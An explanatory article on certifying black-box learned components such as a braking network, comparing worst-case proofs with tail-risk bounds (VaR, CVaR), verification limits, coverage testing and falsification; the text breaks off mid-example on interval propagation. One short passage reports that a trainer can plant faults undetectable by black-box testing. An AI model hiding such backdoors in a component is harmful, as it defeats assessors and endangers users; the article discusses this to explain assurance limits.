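# Worst-case guarantees and tail-risk bounds for certifying black-box learned components

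## What is certified and how the two kinds of guarantee are defined

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of programming by hand. It is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. Typical tasks include detecting pedestrians in a car's camera image and steering an aircraft. Certifying such a component means establishing, to a standard that a regulator or a customer accepts, that it is safe enough to use.

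A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a learned component never fails on a stated set of inputs. A tail-risk bound is a limit on how often or how badly the component fails when inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts both as guaranteed safety, a term it applies to systems that are certain to meet their specification and to systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

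### A braking component and its requirement

In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, the learned component is a neural network that computes from the sensor readings when and how hard to brake. The system is the whole car, including the sensors, the brakes, the tyres and the ordinary software that passes on the network's commands. One run of the system is one encounter with a pedestrian who steps into the car's path.

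The specification is a precise statement of what the component or system must do, against which anyone can check it. Here it is that the car must stop at least a required gap short of the pedestrian. Write $g$ for the required gap and $d$ for the gap that the car actually leaves, with $d$ negative if the car comes to rest beyond the place where the pedestrian stood. The loss of the run is

$$L = g - d,$$

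the number of metres by which the car misses the requirement. Zero or less means that the car met it. If the required gap is 3 metres, a loss of −2 means that the car stopped 5 metres short, and a loss of 1 means that it stopped 2 metres short, which is a failure although nobody was hurt. At a loss of 20 the car ended up 17 metres too far.

Researchers compute similar numbers for requirements much more complicated than a gap. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. It scores each run by its robustness, which is roughly the size of the disturbance the run could absorb before it broke the requirement. In one example, a delivery robot has to visit two regions in order and keep out of two others. A path that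 cuts through a forbidden region scores −0.15, one that barely avoids it scores 0.01, and four safer paths score 0.25. Higher robustness is better, so converting these scores to losses reverses their signs, giving 0.15, −0.01 and −0.25. Much of the literature reports robustness, and a reader who forgets the sign will mistake good results for bad ones.

The loss depends on the whole encounter between a system and its surroundings. The same braking command may leave plenty of room on dry asphalt and none on ice. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a rule against hitting pedestrians concerns the pedestrians as well as the car, so checking it requires checking the car and its surroundings together. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) similarly holds that safety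 has meaning mainly for a system in its context, although engineers can state properties of a component, such as its accuracy, that are relevant to safety.

The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the system is allowed to work, for instance city streets at up to 50 km/h with no snow on the ground. The operational profile, a term from software engineering, is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. Two towns can fall within the same domain but have different profiles, for instance because one has many more schools. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) represents the profile as a function that gives each input its probability.

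### The worst-case guarantee

Let $x$ stand for everything that can differ from one encounter to the next, such as the pedestrian's path, the light, the wetness of the road and the noise in the sensors, and let $L(x)$ be the loss that results. For a stated set $X$ of such encounters, a worst-case guarantee is a proof that

$$\sup_{x \in X} L(x) \le 0.$$

In words, the largest loss anywhere in $X$ is at most zero. The formula contains no probabilities, so an encounter that happens once in a century counts as much as one that happens every morning. A single $x$ with a positive loss invalidates the guarantee.

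A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement for a given network, or to find an input that violates it. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. A sound verifier may run out of time and give no answer, but it never reports an unsafe network as safe. Falsification only searches for failures. Corso and colleagues define it as finding a disturbance in the environment that makes the system violate its specification. Falsification can show that failures exist, but even a million attempts that find none do not prove that the untried inputs are safe.

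The value of a worst-case guarantee depends on $X$, which would ideally be the whole operational domain but is often far smaller in practice. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, gives local robustness as an example of a property that verifiers can check. A network is locally robust at an input if no change to that input smaller than some fixed amount changes the output. For the braking component, this might mean that slightly altering the pixels in one picture of a pedestrian never changes the decision to brake. This is a worst-case guarantee about the component's output, but $X$ contains only that picture and slight alterations of it.

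### Failure probability, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Now suppose that encounters arrive at random from the operational profile, so that $L$ is a random number. The simplest measure of risk is the failure probability,

$$p = P(L > 0),$$

the chance that the car misses the required gap on a run drawn from the profile. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, works with the same quantity under the name of probability of failure on demand. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, Bensalem and colleagues identify it with the error rate, each input weighted by how often it turns up. Every failure counts as one, whether the car misses by a centimetre or by the length of a bus.

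Value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which engineers took over from finance, keep the size of the loss. Both need a risk level $\alpha$, a number such as 0.99 that fixes how far into the tail of bad outcomes the measure looks. The value-at-risk is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{\, z : P(L \le z) \ge \alpha \,\},$$

the smallest number $z$ such that the loss stays at or below $z$ in at least a share $\alpha$ of encounters. The loss therefore exceeds it with probability at most $1-\alpha$. A VaR of zero or less at level $\alpha$ is the same thing as a failure probability of at most $1-\alpha$.

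The conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of encounters:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf_{z} \left\{ z + \frac{E[\max(L - z,\, 0)]}{1-\alpha} \right\}.$$

In this expression, $z$ is a threshold, and the fraction adds the mean amount by which losses exceed it, scaled up because the tail is only a small part of all encounters. The expression is smallest when $z$ equals the VaR. Many texts give a shorter definition, the mean of all losses at or above the VaR, and Lindemann and colleagues point out that it is valid when the loss has a continuous distribution. When a single loss value has positive probability, the shorter definition can be badly wrong, as the next example shows. CVaR is never below VaR, so a CVaR of zero or less also limits the failure probability to $1-\alpha$. Researchers disagree about which of these measures a certificate should use.

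### Two components with the same failure rate

Suppose a supplier offers two versions of the braking component, A and B. In 999 of 1,000 encounters, both leave 2 metres more than the required gap, a loss of −2. In the remaining encounter, A falls short of the required gap by 1 metre and B by 20 metres.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 1 | 20 |
| Failure probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
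| 99% VaR | −2 | −2 |
| 99% CVaR | −1.7 | 0.2 |

Components A and B have the same failure probability, one in 1,000 encounters, and the same 99% VaR, −2, because the loss is −2 in well over 99% of encounters. The 99% CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1% of encounters, which in 1,000 encounters means the failure and nine ordinary ones. This average is (9 × (−2) + 1) / 10 = −1.7 for component A and (9 × (−2) + 20) / 10 = 0.2 for component B. The formula with $z = -2$ gives the same values. The shorter definition would not, because every loss is at or above −2, so the tail would include all 1,000 encounters and the means would be −1.997 for A and −1.978 for B.

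Neither component has a worst-case guarantee over any set that includes its bad encounter, but A passes a test that requires a 99% CVaR of at most zero, and B fails it. A passes despite its known failure because the nine comfortable stops in its tail more than offset the one short stop. If the assessor gave no credit for spare room and counted every safe stop as a loss of zero, A's CVaR would be 0.1 and B's would be 2. Both would then fail the test, as would any other component with a failure probability above zero.

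The verdict also depends on the risk level. At 98%, the tail contains twenty encounters, and B passes with an average of −0.9. At 99.9%, the tail contains only the failure, so the CVaR is 1 for A and 20 for B, and neither passes. No theorem determines $\alpha$, so someone has to choose it. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) construct a related pair of controllers with equal VaR, only one of which still meets its requirement in the bad tail. CVaR distinguishes that pair too.

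### Risk level and confidence

The figures in the table are true of A and B by assumption. A real assessor has only a sample of runs, which can mislead. Someone who tests either component in 100 random encounters has about a 90% chance of seeing only losses of −2.

A tail-risk bound is an upper bound on the failure probability, the VaR or the CVaR that holds with stated confidence, and confidence is the probability, over the random draw of test samples, that the computed bound is true. If $U$ is the bound that the assessor computes from the sample, then for the CVaR

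$$P\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) \le U\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence. The risk level $\alpha$ concerns encounters on the road, and $\delta$ concerns the luck of the people who did the testing.

Akella and colleagues ran a four-legged robot through 50 trials with randomly placed obstacles, and it stayed safe in every one. They conclude, with about 99.5% confidence, that it stays safe with a probability of at least 90%. A robot that failed in more than 10% of runs would have a probability below 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of staying safe in all 50. For a fixed number of safe runs, a stronger claim comes with less confidence, so the same 50 trials support a safety probability of at least 99% with only about 40% confidence.

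Terminology and notation differ between papers. Akella and colleagues use β for the share of runs in the tail, writing 0.01 where others would write 0.99, but call it a "confidence level" when they define VaR. Lindemann and colleagues use β for the risk level and δ for the chance that the bound is wrong. A "95% bound" may therefore refer to either the risk level or the probability that the bound holds, and the only way to tell is to check the paper's definitions.

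Confidence covers bad luck in sampling, but not test runs drawn from the wrong profile. An assessor who is unsure of the profile can name an ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions any of which might be the true one, and look for a bound that holds for all of them. CVaR already does this in a limited way, since the 99% CVaR equals the highest average loss under any profile that makes no encounter more than 100 times as frequent as in the original profile. For component A, the worst such profile raises the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, so the average loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7, the figure in the table.

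### What the assessor can see

Which certificate an assessor can produce depends a good deal on their access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define white-box access as full access to the system, including the weights and the intermediate values inside the network. With black-box access, the assessor can only choose inputs, run the system and study the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that no audit should have less. Corso and colleagues use "black box" more broadly, for any system that is unknown or too complex to reason about, so even a large network with published weights may count as one.

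Outsiders often get only black-box access. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside audits of the leading AI systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation, because developers kept most other details private. Their evidence concerns large general-purpose models, but a car maker that buys a braking unit from a supplier may well be in the same position, since the weights are the supplier's product and the supplier has good reason to keep them private. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that manufacturers build their assurance case, the structured argument that a product is safe, on the cases of their suppliers. The manufacturer, known as the integrator, could then adopt a supplier's claim about a component without inspecting its internals.

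Black-box access limits worst-case guarantees more than tail-risk bounds. A neural network verifier uses the network's weights. Corso and colleagues note that with queries alone, complete coverage may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs. A tail-risk bound needs only runs. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) derive bounds on failure probability, VaR and CVaR from simulated runs, whatever method produced the controller. A regulator or integrator who cannot inspect the component can therefore obtain a tail-risk bound, but usually cannot prove a worst-case guarantee.

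Researchers disagree about whether a bound on the tail is an acceptable substitute when a proof over all inputs is unavailable. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) insist on proof. They mean that tests alone are not enough for high-risk systems and that any guarantee, even one about probabilities, should come from a verifier working on an explicit mathematical model of the world. Bensalem and colleagues would accept a bound, because they think existing methods do not deliver provable guarantees for learned components and that a provable statistical guarantee is the achievable goal. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would rest safety on neither, because they consider a near-complete understanding of learned components infeasible. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they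 urge engineers to assure the "safe use of AI" and stop pursuing "safe AI".

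## Why learned components are hard to verify at all

Engineers can make ordinary software extremely reliable, though with great effort. Bensalem and colleagues attribute this to the software having a specification. They doubt that learned components can be as reliable, because these usually lack a specification and come from a training process too complicated to follow. The lack of a specification hampers both proofs and tests, since each needs a criterion for telling right outputs from wrong ones.

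### The missing specification

Developers use machine learning mainly for tasks they cannot program. Nobody can write down, for example, which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) argues that stating the correct behaviour by hand, input by input, is no easier than programming the task. The National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the same difficulty about recognising a car in an image. It treats the training examples as the component's real specification, but an incomplete one, since nobody can record every camera image together with every possible laser scanner reading. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two examples should call for a response between theirs.

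The braking requirement is a minimum gap in metres. Measuring the gap after each run shows whether the car met the requirement, which is enough for a tail-risk bound. A proof over all encounters also needs a formula that connects the pedestrian on the road to the pixels in the camera. Bensalem and colleagues describe a specification language with a predicate that is true exactly when an object is a pedestrian. Requirements in this language are precise, but a verifier that works on pixel values cannot compute the predicate, because its truth depends on what is actually on the road.

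Verifiers therefore prove something else in place of correctness, most often local robustness. In symbols, a network $f$ is robust at an input $x$ within a radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, observe that research still centres on this property, because it remains well defined for images and text, where a specification of what the network should do is often impractical or impossible to write. A typical case is the network in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), which locates the centre of a path in images of 112 × 112 pixels. The property that its developers set out to verify is that a slight change to a given image moves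 the output only slightly.

A network can be robust without being correct. For example, a network that reports an empty road for every input satisfies the robustness formula everywhere. Researchers usually guard against this by taking images that a person has labelled and requiring the network to give the same label to every input in a neighbourhood around each image. The proof then covers only those neighbourhoods, while *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers would like to know about all relevant inputs.

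Those surroundings are very small. Geng and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They show a training image of a 1 that an attacker can make the network misread as an 8 by changing each pixel by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Any neighbourhood of that image in which the network is provably correct must therefore have a radius below 0.2, and new images of the same digit lie farther away than that. Neighbourhoods of the training images covered none of the unseen test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls the use of data as a specification "extremely overfitted".

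Geng and colleagues propose specifying regions by the network's internal activity instead. For each digit, they find a set of neurons that are nearly always on or nearly always off when the network processes that digit. They then prove that no input with this pattern receives a different label. The proved regions covered up to 84% of the test images. However, the method needs white-box access, and images that share a pattern may be similar only in how the network treats them. One image labeled 7 in the dataset fits the proved pattern for a 1. Geng and colleagues attribute this to a labeling error, but the proof can't show whether the label or the network is wrong.

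Enlarging the neighbourhoods creates the opposite problem, because the right answer can change within them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST network with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. They then altered images within that limit to look like different digits. The network kept its original answers, as the proof required, so it agreed with human labellers on only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it established the wrong property, since the network should have changed its answer when the digit changed.

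Alterations by hand led people to change their label for 88% of images at a radius of 0.4 but only 26% at 0.3. A cautious verifier could choose a smaller radius, though Tramèr and colleagues found some added vulnerability even in networks made robust to changes below 0.1. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that avoids the problem is as hard as solving the original classification task. Such a measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

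Small changes to pixels are also a poor model of what happens on a road. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts them with rain, fog and objects that people add to a scene, which all alter many pixels by large amounts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a way to include such changes in a specification. A second network learns to generate altered versions of an image, for example with snow, and the verifier proves that the answer of the network being verified holds for every version the second network can generate. The guarantee depends on how accurately this generator reproduces real conditions, and the generator is itself a learned component without a specification.

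Some tasks do allow a real specification. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives one from older, hand-written algorithms for the same task, requiring the network to agree with at least one of them over stated input ranges. Collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft take a few physical quantities as inputs, and engineers can say which advice is wrong for which values. Perception from images has no comparable algorithms to draw on, and engineers can't say which outputs are wrong for which pixel values.

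Even a good specification may apply to a slightly different program from the one in the car. Alberti and colleagues point out that developers often rescale a network's inputs in separate code that the specification omits, and that most verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a computer rounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers of this annual contest between verifiers had to change their rules for this reason. Earlier contests accepted a counterexample that broke a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could present a counterexample to it, and both could count as right. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs, but Ladner and colleagues concede that counterexamples very close to the boundary still depend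 on how the computer runs the network.

### An open operational domain

A worst-case guarantee requires a stated set of encounters that it covers, but nobody can list all the encounters a car could have in a city. The National Academies call such settings open worlds, where the system will meet new kinds of objects and vehicles even while it stays within its operational domain. For example, a car whose domain is "city streets up to 50 km/h, no snow" could meet a new design of electric scooter without leaving that domain.

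One remedy is to add a detector that raises an alarm at anything unfamiliar. The National Academies explain why this can fail. A network trained to tell cars from bicycles learns only the features that separate the two. A new object that differs from both in some other respect will produce the same internal values as a familiar one, so the detector will miss it. Testing the detector is also difficult, because developers who manage to collect unfamiliar objects usually want to train on them, which makes them familiar. An estimate of the detector's error rate assumes that the unfamiliar objects in the test resemble those the system will encounter in use, and nobody can check that beforehand.

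Detecting the boundary of the domain raises a similar problem. A car that may drive only in clear weather must recognise fog, and if it uses a camera to do so, the fog detector is another learned component with its own errors. A proof about the braking network that holds only within the domain then depends on an unverified network to decide whether the car is inside it.

### Evidence from ordinary software

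Assessors of ordinary safety-critical software test its outputs, but they also read the source code, trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, and check how much of the program the tests have exercised. The code of a learned component consists largely of instructions to multiply, add and compare numbers. A reviewer can confirm that this code is correct without learning how the component responds to pedestrians, for example, because that depends on the weights, and no individual weight implements a specific requirement. The National Academies warn that code analysis and requirement tracing may be insufficient for such components.

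Structural coverage, the share of a program's structure that the tests exercise, was the easiest of these methods to imitate for neural networks. A demanding version from aviation is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). If a program brakes when an object is both a pedestrian and closer than 20 metres, the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the decision on its own. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes how researchers adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating the features in one layer as conditions and those in the next layer as decisions. A simpler measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 international guideline on testing AI systems, lists several such measures, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image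 Recognition* (2024).

In an ordinary program, a branch corresponds to something the programmer meant the program to do, so an untested branch shows that an intended behavior has not been tested. Bensalem and colleagues object that neurons have no such meaning, and that neuron coverage may therefore be unrelated to the properties that matter. The experimental evidence mostly supports them. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary work that found no significant correlation between coverage and either performance or resistance to attack. It adds that a test set might reach high coverage because it shares the training set's biases and so exercises the same learned features.

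Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested a range of coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so most of the gain came from the inputs being new rather than from the errors. The measures were better indicators of how varied a test set was, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations on one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 on another. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found a more basic fault in one of the leading measures, which violates the principles that adding a test should never lower coverage and that the order of the tests should not matter. Coverage can help an assessor notice a monotonous test set if the supplier gives access to the neurons, but it is poor evidence that a component is free of faults.

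### Why nobody can argue from perfection

Assessors of ordinary safety-critical software can also argue from possible perfection. If a program is simple enough and its developers careful enough, it may contain no faults at all, and an assessor can put a probability on that. Bensalem and colleagues consider this argument unavailable for learned components because failures are too easy to find. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that even the most accurate networks lack robustness. The National Academies report that researchers have not got much beyond 70% correct answers under attack on RobustBench, a public benchmark in which attackers alter images slightly. That figure rules out perfection, but it does not estimate the failure probability in use, because deliberate attacks may be rare on the road.

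To explain where the errors come from, Bensalem and colleagues split them into three parts. Let $G(N)$ be the error rate of a trained network $N$ under the operational profile, let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of all networks with the same architecture but different weights, and let $G^*$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. Then

$$G(N) = \underbrace{G(N) - \inf_{N' \in \mathcal{N}} G(N')}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\inf_{N' \in \mathcal{N}} G(N') - G^*}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{G^*}_{\text{Bayes error}}.$$

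Suppose that a pedestrian detector is wrong on 2% of images, that the best possible weights would bring this down to 1.2%, and that an ideal classifier would still be wrong on 0.3%. The estimation error is 0.8 percentage points, which better training could remove. The approximation error is 0.9 points, and reducing it requires a different architecture. The Bayes error is 0.3 points, which training cannot remove because the images themselves are ambiguous, such as a dark shape that one person labels a pedestrian and another a post. Better sensors or more careful labelling may reduce this error, but a camera cannot capture what is hidden around a corner.

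A component would be perfect only if all three parts of the split were zero. The split does not help much in proving that they are small, because nobody knows the best weights or the ideal classifier for a real task. Statistical learning theory offers upper limits on the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate on new data, but for large networks these limits are usually too loose to be useful. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency acknowledges this in its guidance on machine learning but still asks applicants there for such limits.

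### Retraining and the loss of evidence

A proof about a network holds for one set of weights, and test results describe the version that was tested. When developers change a module of an ordinary program, they can often work out which other parts depend on it and repeat only the affected checks. But retraining a network can change all its weights at once. A braking component retrained to recognise electric scooters may have become worse at recognising pedestrians at dusk, and developers need new evidence to find out whether it has.

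Developers cannot keep a certificate valid by freezing the component, at least not in an open world. The National Academies require engineers in that setting to keep detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining. Bensalem and colleagues likewise describe engineering learned components as a continuous loop between development and operation. Each pass makes the component fit its surroundings better but removes the basis for the last certificate. It also uses up test data, because a failure added to the next training set can no longer serve as an independent test. In healthcare, where new patient records arrive all the time, *Science of Safe AI* identifies a lack of statistical tools that allow retraining while keeping evaluation rigorous.

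### Whether existing methods reach a provable guarantee

Bensalem and colleagues base their verdict on the limits of each existing method. Exact verifiers give definite answers, but mostly about robustness and only for small networks. Methods that compute approximate bounds can handle up to about 10,000 neurons, whereas networks in practical use have millions. Testing works on large networks and finds faults, but it cannot show that none remain. No analysis before deployment removes the uncertainty about the environment.

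Bensalem and colleagues propose instead to certify the network together with a runtime monitor, a program that checks every input during operation. The monitor sorts past cases into boxes of similar inputs or similar internal values, and marks each box as good or bad according to whether the network's decisions in it were correct. It accepts a new decision that falls into a good box and rejects one that falls into a bad box. The recorded cases in a box give a statistical upper bound on the error rate there, and a second calculation bounds how often future inputs will fall outside the boxes. A monitor that rejected everything would make the component safe but useless, so whether the approach is practical depends on the quality of the boxes. The 2023 paper proposes combining the two bounds into one guarantee but leaves the derivation to future work.

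Later assessments support the negative half of their argument, that no method delivers a provable guarantee. The National Academies describe the classes of attack that formal methods can cover as "highly restrictive", add that the methods do not scale to large networks, and conclude that verification has to rely on testing. Ladner and colleagues, who organise the contest between the best verifiers, still call neural network verification an open problem in 2026. *Science of Safe AI* is a little more favourable and cites the collision-avoidance networks as a case where verifiers can check meaningful properties. The claim is therefore too strong for networks with a few well-understood inputs, but it still holds for networks that interpret camera images.

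### What queries alone can prove

An assessor with only black-box access faces a further limit, even if the component has a perfect specification. Suppose the assessor tests the braking component in finitely many encounters and sees no failure. If the inputs vary continuously, there are untested encounters between the tested ones. A second component could match the first in every tested encounter but fail in any one of these. Both would produce the same test record, so the assessor cannot tell from it which component they have. Requiring the loss to vary continuously does not help, because the failure can be confined to an arbitrarily small region.

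A digital component has a finite number of inputs, so an assessor can test them all if there are few enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* proposes checking every valid input in a discretised input space against a formal specification. But a 784-pixel image with 256 shades of grey can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, which is far too many to test.

To exclude failures between the tests, the assessor must assume something about how fast the loss can change. Scale each of the $d$ inputs to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the maximum norm:

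$$|L(x) - L(y)| \le K\, \|x - y\|_\infty .$$

Suppose also that every test shows a loss of $-m$, which is a margin of $m$ below failure. A test at $x_i$ then rules out failure at every point within a distance of $m/K$, since the loss cannot climb from $-m$ to above zero over so short a way. These points form a cube with sides of length $2m/K$ and volume $(2m/K)^d$. The cubes around all the tests must together fill the whole input space, which has a volume of 1, so the number of tests $n$ satisfies

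$$n \ge \left(\frac{K}{2m}\right)^{d}.$$

Fewer tests than this are not enough, however they are placed. If some point lies farther than $m/K$ from every test, the function $-m + K \min_i \|x - x_i\|_\infty$ satisfies the assumption, matches every test result and is positive at that point. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help either, because all the results are the same.

If the braking component's loss changes by at most 20 metres per unit and every test leaves 1 metre to spare, then $K/2m = 10$. With 6 inputs, such as the speeds and starting positions of the car and the pedestrian, the assessor needs a million tests, which would take twelve days in a simulator that runs one encounter per second. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs, the assessor needs 10⁷⁸⁴ tests. Even with a larger margin, so that $K/2m = 2$, the method still takes about 10²³⁶ tests, and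 the navigation network's images have sixteen times as many pixels.

The assessor also has to know $K$, which queries cannot establish. The loss might change much faster between two tests than the results suggest, for the same reason that it might be positive there. A trustworthy value has to come from the weights or the physics of the system, so someone with more than black-box access has to supply it. A tail-risk bound avoids this calculation because the number of random runs it needs does not depend on $d$, but it does not rule out failures.

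### Searching for failures

Exhaustive testing is infeasible, so assessors look for failures where they expect them. Falsification searches for inputs that maximise the loss. The search program runs an encounter, records the loss, changes something, such as when the pedestrian steps out, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The program needs only inputs and outputs. A positive loss ends the search and gives engineers a concrete failure they can replay, which is valuable whatever certificate they want. In the workflow that Bensalem and colleagues describe, formal verification begins only after such searches have stopped finding errors.

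Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for failures that are also likely. An algorithm chooses the disturbances in a simulation one time step at a time, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace. It receives a reward for causing a failure or coming close to one, and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. Over many runs it learns, by reinforcement learning or a similar method, to find the most probable path to a failure. The penalty keeps it from reporting only implausible cases, such as a pedestrian running backwards into the road while every sensor fails.

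Guided searches can miss a failure however long they run, because they depend on the loss rising as they get closer to it, which may not happen. The two braking components with a single failure in 1,000 encounters had a loss of exactly −2 metres in all the others, so a search could do no better than guess. Random encounters that all turn out safe support a tail-risk bound, because they are a fair sample from the operational profile. The encounters in a guided search are not a fair sample, because the program chooses each one based on the last. A search that finds no failure therefore doesn't prove that the component is safe or, without further assumptions, show how likely it is to fail.

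Someone may also have hidden the failure on purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a component can plant faults in it that no efficient black-box test will find.

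## The case for worst-case guarantees

A completed proof rules out even a deliberately hidden fault, as long as the inputs that trigger it lie in the set the proof covers. Supporters of worst-case guarantees see this as their main advantage over testing, because a proof covers inputs nobody thought to try.

A benchmark in the 2026 verification contest, which Ladner and colleagues describe, shows the difference. Its designers set 60 tasks on two networks and hid counterexamples in some of them, in places that the usual search, projected gradient descent, tends to miss. This search starts from an input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the loss fastest. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that runs this search before it attempts a proof, found no counterexamples, while the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

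Proofs also hold against an adversary. A failure that occurs once in a billion random encounters hardly matters until someone learns how to cause it, for instance with a pattern printed on a jacket. Its frequency then depends on the attacker. A worst-case guarantee over a set that includes the jacket holds however often people wear it, but it doesn't cover attacks outside the set. For the same reason, the assessor doesn't need to know the operational profile. The proof stays valid when the profile changes, for example because a town opens three new schools.

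Finally, other people can recheck a proof. A verifier can in principle write out every step, and a much simpler program can then check the steps, so a regulator need not trust the supplier's software. This is still rare in practice. In the contest, an entrant that claims a counterexample must supply it, but the organisers accept a claimed proof unless a competitor produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

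Demand for such guarantees is most concrete in aviation. Certification authorities expect high-assurance methods for safety-critical functions, including evidence that a network has no unintended behaviour. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, therefore contributed a benchmark of networks that estimate how long a part will last before it needs replacing. Some of the benchmark's 62 tasks involve checking whether the estimate stays within an expected range for given sensor readings. Seven tools solved all 62 tasks.

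### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance from single networks to AI systems that act in the world. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. For the braking component, the world model would have to cover tyre grip, sensor noise and the ways pedestrians move. Anyone could then audit the certificate and, if they doubted the result, see which assumption to challenge.

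Critics question the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that for most of the threats people worry about, nobody has a model of the physical world accurate enough for a proof to hold in reality. Even a good model would require measuring the starting conditions in more detail than anyone can. Supporters can answer that the model need not be accurate if it is cautious, meaning that it allows everything the real world might do and perhaps more. But the more a model allows, the harder it is to find any system that is safe in it.

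The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that began under Dalrymple's direction to develop the proposal's modelling and proof tools. The proposal also relies on AI systems to do much of the laborious formal work, and one result from the 2026 contest is somewhat encouraging. Vibecheck, a verifier from Stony Brook University, came second among 13 tools, with no answers marked wrong. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, write it in two months. That is good evidence that AI can make verifiers easier to build, but it has little bearing on Dickson's objection, because the contest supplies every specification and requires no model of the world.

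### A verifier at work on two neurons

Most verifiers are designed for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one by zero, so that $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a network with two of them,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The property to prove is $y \le 3$, so the loss is $y - 3$.

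The simplest method, interval propagation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to be conclusive, because the method treats the two neurons separately. They can't both return 2, since the first would need $x_2 = 1$ and the second $x_2 = -1$.

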